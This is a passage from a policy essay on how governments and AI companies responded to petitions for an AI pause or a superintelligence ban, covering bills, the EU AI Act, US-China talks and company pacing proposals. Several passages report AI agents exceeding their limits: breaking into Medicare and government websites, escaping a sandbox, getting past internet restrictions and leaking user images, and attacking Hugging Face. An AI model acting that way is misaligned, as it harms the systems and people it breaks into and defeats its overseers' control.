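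The administration has offered some substitutes for the regulation that petitioners want. A week after the speech in New York, the heads of the biggest AI companies had lunch at the White House and promised to "self-police", as Tom's Hardware puts it. The accord they signed is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but doesn't limit what anyone may build. Trump also asked the companies to sign a pledge protecting households from higher electricity costs, which responds to the local protests over data centres but doesn't address superintelligence.

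Some state governors have gone further. Gavin Newsom of California signed an order in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Neither proposal is a ban. Both governors are possible candidates for president in 2028.

### Talks with China

Trump objected to a "globalist scheme" but was still willing to deal with China on AI. Three days after his speech, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the American side announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. The two governments had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but announced no agreement on limits.

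This is probably the most useful thing either government has done for the petitioners, even though it restricts nothing. The treaty that Scher and colleagues designed depends most on the United States and China, and Miotti wants bilateral agreements to come first. An incident channel would also give each side some practice at reporting failures it would rather hide. But governments can talk for years without conceding anything, and Trump has not said he would accept a limit if Xi did.

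China's official statements endorse human control of AI in general terms. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the foreign ministry called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither proposal would prohibit superintelligence. In the initiative, the ministry also objected to countries obstructing others' AI development, a criticism aimed at American controls on chips. A Chinese negotiator could therefore agree with the petitioners about human control but reject the export restrictions that many of them rely on to enforce it.

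### European rules without a ban

In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act gave one of the most direct official responses to the pause letter. They wrote that they shared its central concern but not some of its more alarming claims. They promised rules designed for the most powerful models and called for a global summit on AI.

The finished Act includes such rules, which have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Sanders and Casar's bill uses the same threshold, but would require American developers to stop above it rather than meet additional requirements.

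The recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain its purpose, list models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks. The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But the Act mainly governs models that companies offer in Europe. A laboratory in California could keep its best model to itself and use it only to design the next one, largely outside these rules, which is what the petitioners fear most.

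### The United Nations, Canada and Australia

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report every year on AI's opportunities and risks. The reports can inform policy but may not prescribe it, and they do not cover military uses. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a scientific consensus without saying who would establish it. The UN panel could plausibly help with that eventually, but it has no mandate to decide whether superintelligence is safe enough to build. It also can't recommend policy, which leaves it far from the enforceable agreement that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for by the end of 2026. Altman and Amodei took their own warnings to the Security Council in September, where Amodei said that badly managed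 AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. The Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute have argued for a treaty at Canadian legislative hearings. The government's earlier proposal for a general AI law died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so legislators who support an international agreement have no national statute to build on.

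In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had got into the website of Medicare, the public health insurance plan, and reached non-public files. OpenAI had reported this in an email to a department's generic address. Albanese complained to Altman and set up a task force to review whether existing procedures can cope with such cases. The task force is a modest step, but the breach got the prime minister's personal attention within weeks, which few petitions anywhere have done.

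### Evidence of influence in official records

S. 4214 quotes both petitions, so its drafters must have known the texts and expected them to help persuade others. The quotations do not prove that Sanders would have acted differently without the petitions. Sponsors generally write findings to support a decision they have already made, and this bill's conditions come from the concerns of unions, environmentalists and people who live near data centres.

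The superintelligence ban does much more of what the petitioners asked for than the data centre moratorium does, but the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced it without mentioning a petition. The office instead cited the recent break-ins and the companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" if it couldn't make its technology safe, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar pledges, which Sanders accused them of not keeping. ControlAI advised on the bill, however, so someone who searched official documents for the names of petitions would credit the campaigners with the moratorium and miss their part in the ban.

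Officials can also cite a petition in support of something its signatories didn't request. In December Sanders again supported his case with the warning from "more than 1,000 scientists", which Curi links to *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories were AI company employees, not all of them scientists, and it didn't propose a pause or a ban.

Timing is the least reliable evidence that a petition influenced a government. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT within days of the pause letter, but its order was about privacy. The evidence of influence is stronger in the EU, where legislators answered the letter by name and then wrote rules for powerful models. However, EU governments had agreed in December 2022, three months before the letter was published, that the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI. The letter may have made the rules stricter or only more urgent.

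Better evidence would be a change that officials made because campaigners asked for it. The ban bill may contain an example. Sanders and Casar narrowed its definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. ControlAI may have suggested the change, but a company, a Senate lawyer or a colleague could have suggested it instead. The offices' correspondence would probably show who did, but Congress has exempted its records from the Freedom of Information Act.

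## How the AI companies responded

No leading AI company carried out the six-month training pause that the March 2023 letter called for. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or postponed parts of their work several times, and their chief executives began to ask for limits on the whole industry. The companies mostly cited their own models' behavior as the reason for these decisions.

### The pause that nobody took

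Six months after the letter came out, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found AI developers "still charging ahead". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had answered the letter in April at an MIT event. Business Insider quotes him as agreeing with "parts of the thrust" but complaining that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". He pointed out that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, so that it could study the model's safety. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he also said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for "some time".

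If that was true, OpenAI was for the moment meeting the letter's literal request. But it was following its own schedule, and the letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify. Altman signed the one-sentence extinction statement that May (Fortune, 2023), but doing so did not commit OpenAI to anything.

Elon Musk had already set up a new AI company when he signed the pause letter. A business filing dates his X.AI Corporation to 9 March 2023, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, and the letter came out on 22 March. A company with no model yet had little to lose from a six-month halt on systems beyond GPT-4, and could have used the time to catch up. Nobody has shown that this was Musk's reason for signing, but the possibility made the letter easy to dismiss. Reid Hoffman, who had a commercial interest of his own as a co-founder of the AI company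 Inflection, told Axios that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic later gave a better reason for ignoring the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research but a weaker answer to the letter as a whole, which also asked for new regulators and outside audits. Governments could have started on those without a more capable model to study.

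### After the Statement on Superintelligence

O'Brien (2025) wrote on the day of the launch that the Statement on Superintelligence was "squarely aimed" at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the 2023 letter. The companies did not heed the new statement either and kept developing more capable models.

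Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is probably the closest thing to a reply from a chief executive in the following months. He complained about people who had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He was referring to an earlier wave of alarm, but the complaint applies equally well to a demand for prohibition. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was committing Anthropic to the race by insisting that others would go ahead regardless.

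OpenAI was already in a legal dispute with some of its critics when the superintelligence statement came out. A week earlier, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that the company had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits as part of its court battle with Musk. The non-profits called the subpoenas intimidation. Given the timing, the subpoenas can't have been a reaction to the statement.

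On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge that resembled what the petitioners wanted. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models, had committed it to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't in place. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### The executives ask for pacing

The companies' tone changed in July, when Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed their employees' letter asking for tools to slow AI development. In akrolsmir's saved copy of the list, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. About three-quarters of the signatories therefore worked at the two companies that endorsed the letter. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, according to Fortune.

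By 11 September Altman had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause at an OpenAI all-staff meeting. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman wanted to coordinate the pause with rival laboratories, and that agreement might be difficult. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* came out within a day or so. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

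Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets outsiders watch the company without slowing it down. The second step also requires the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which normally bars competitors from agreeing to limit their products.

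Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit him to any policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg was the main exception. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and that each company could decide for itself when to wait, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

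### A speed limit and a measure of intelligence

Amodei went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development remained "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted Congress to regulate companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. They would also have to undergo outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Officials could block the training or use of a model that didn't meet safety standards suited to its abilities. Finally, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next generation.

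The waiting period limits how fast the feedback loop can run by setting a minimum time for each doubling of ability. If each doubling requires a new model, and no new model may work on its successor for 90 days, a company can complete at most about four doublings a year. With a 60-day wait the maximum is six, and with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily it is 26. A company could still make bigger jumps between models or let older models continue the research during the wait, so the limit is less strict than it looks. Even so, Amodei's proposal addresses recursive self-improvement more directly than the best-known petitions do, although he rejects the pauses and bans they call for.

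A few hours later, OpenAI published a reply of sorts, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. They suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

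Like the Statement on Superintelligence, this would make further progress depend on proof of safety. But the executives don't say who would judge the proof. Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that they don't mention government intervention or any way to enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A laboratory could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became considerably more capable.

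### What the companies stopped, and why

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic | Some evaluations | Models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Security and alignment concerns after a model escaped its test environment |
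| 15 September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work, after agents got past restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January at the earliest | Protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment |
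| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | A need to get better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI's decisions followed specific failures. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, connects the August pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, also reports that the company cited security and alignment. Before the September pause, an agent on a search task had used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also got into government websites without permission. OpenAI's researchers found the problem with the shelved release before launch, and Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls the decision to shelve it one of the clearest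 recent cases of a company holding back a model because it couldn't trust the model's behaviour.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered Anthropic's delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

No company cited a petition among its reasons. Altman and Brockman don't mention one when they discuss the September pause. Amodei's first essay links to two, the 2023 letter, which he dismisses, and the employees' letter, from which he took the phrase "pacing the frontier". He had signed the employees' letter himself, so repeating its language was hardly a response to outside pressure. A company might not admit that campaigners had influenced it, but the timing also suggests that the incidents prompted the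 pauses. OpenAI paused training within weeks of a break-in in August and within days of one in September, whereas nine months passed between the superintelligence statement and the first pause in the table.

Public alarm may still have affected what executives said. According to Siddiqui, Altman's talk of a coordinated pause came after the security disclosures and former researchers' viral warnings. Those warnings reached far more people in a few days than most petitions reach in a year.

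Much of the competition also continued despite the pauses. *AI #196*, by Zvi, mentions that OpenAI had released newer versions of Astra and of its Sol model by late November, and it was unclear whether the company's September pause was over. Hassabis's support for pacing evidently didn't require Google to stop launching models. The company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on Amodei's essay. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

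### The dispute over motive

Some critics accept that Amodei is worried but think his remedy is far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, written after the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the figure to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks. The 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

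The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a slowdown of a year or two would be enough. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. The group therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused any deal, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei's objection that a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first is much weaker against this plan, because the pause would end if the talks failed.

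Amodei hasn't made clear whether he would want a pause that China joined. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to clarify this, since Amodei also opposes stopping because of AI's benefits and because he believes it can be built safely. If those two reasons are decisive, he would oppose a pause even under a perfectly verified treaty, and competition isn't the real obstacle.

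Other critics suspect marketing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, and rose 7 or 8% on the morning the essay came out. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

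The best evidence in the same article that the delay was real is that Anthropic had already disclosed it as a risk to investors in its stock market filing of 26 October, where a false statement could have serious legal consequences. The company therefore didn't invent the delay for the essay, though it may well have chosen a convenient moment to publicise it. The share price is weak evidence, because an index provider was adding the stock that day and funds had to buy it. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates in future if they had the promised access, but Zvi reports that the laboratories aren't giving it in full.

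The suspicion that Anthropic wants rules to keep out competitors has some basis too. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker that only firms with many lawyers could comply, so the incumbents would write the rules and shut out everyone else. But the principles cover companies at or near the frontier, which excludes most start-ups, and the waiting period would set back the leader most, because a rival a few months behind could catch up while the leader waits to use its newest model for research. A company that cared only about protecting its position would be unlikely to propose a waiting period, though it might like the audits and risk reports.

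The companies say that none of them can slow down much alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. In OpenAI's essay, Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they have to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

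This is true of long delays, but the companies have shown that they can manage short ones. According to Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. It remained a leading developer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait but wants Congress to impose one of 60 to 90 days, a comparison that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays from Reuters. The difference suggests roughly how long Anthropic thinks it can wait alone. If it means what it says about competition, it should be willing to wait the full 60 to 90 days as soon as its main rivals agree to do the same.
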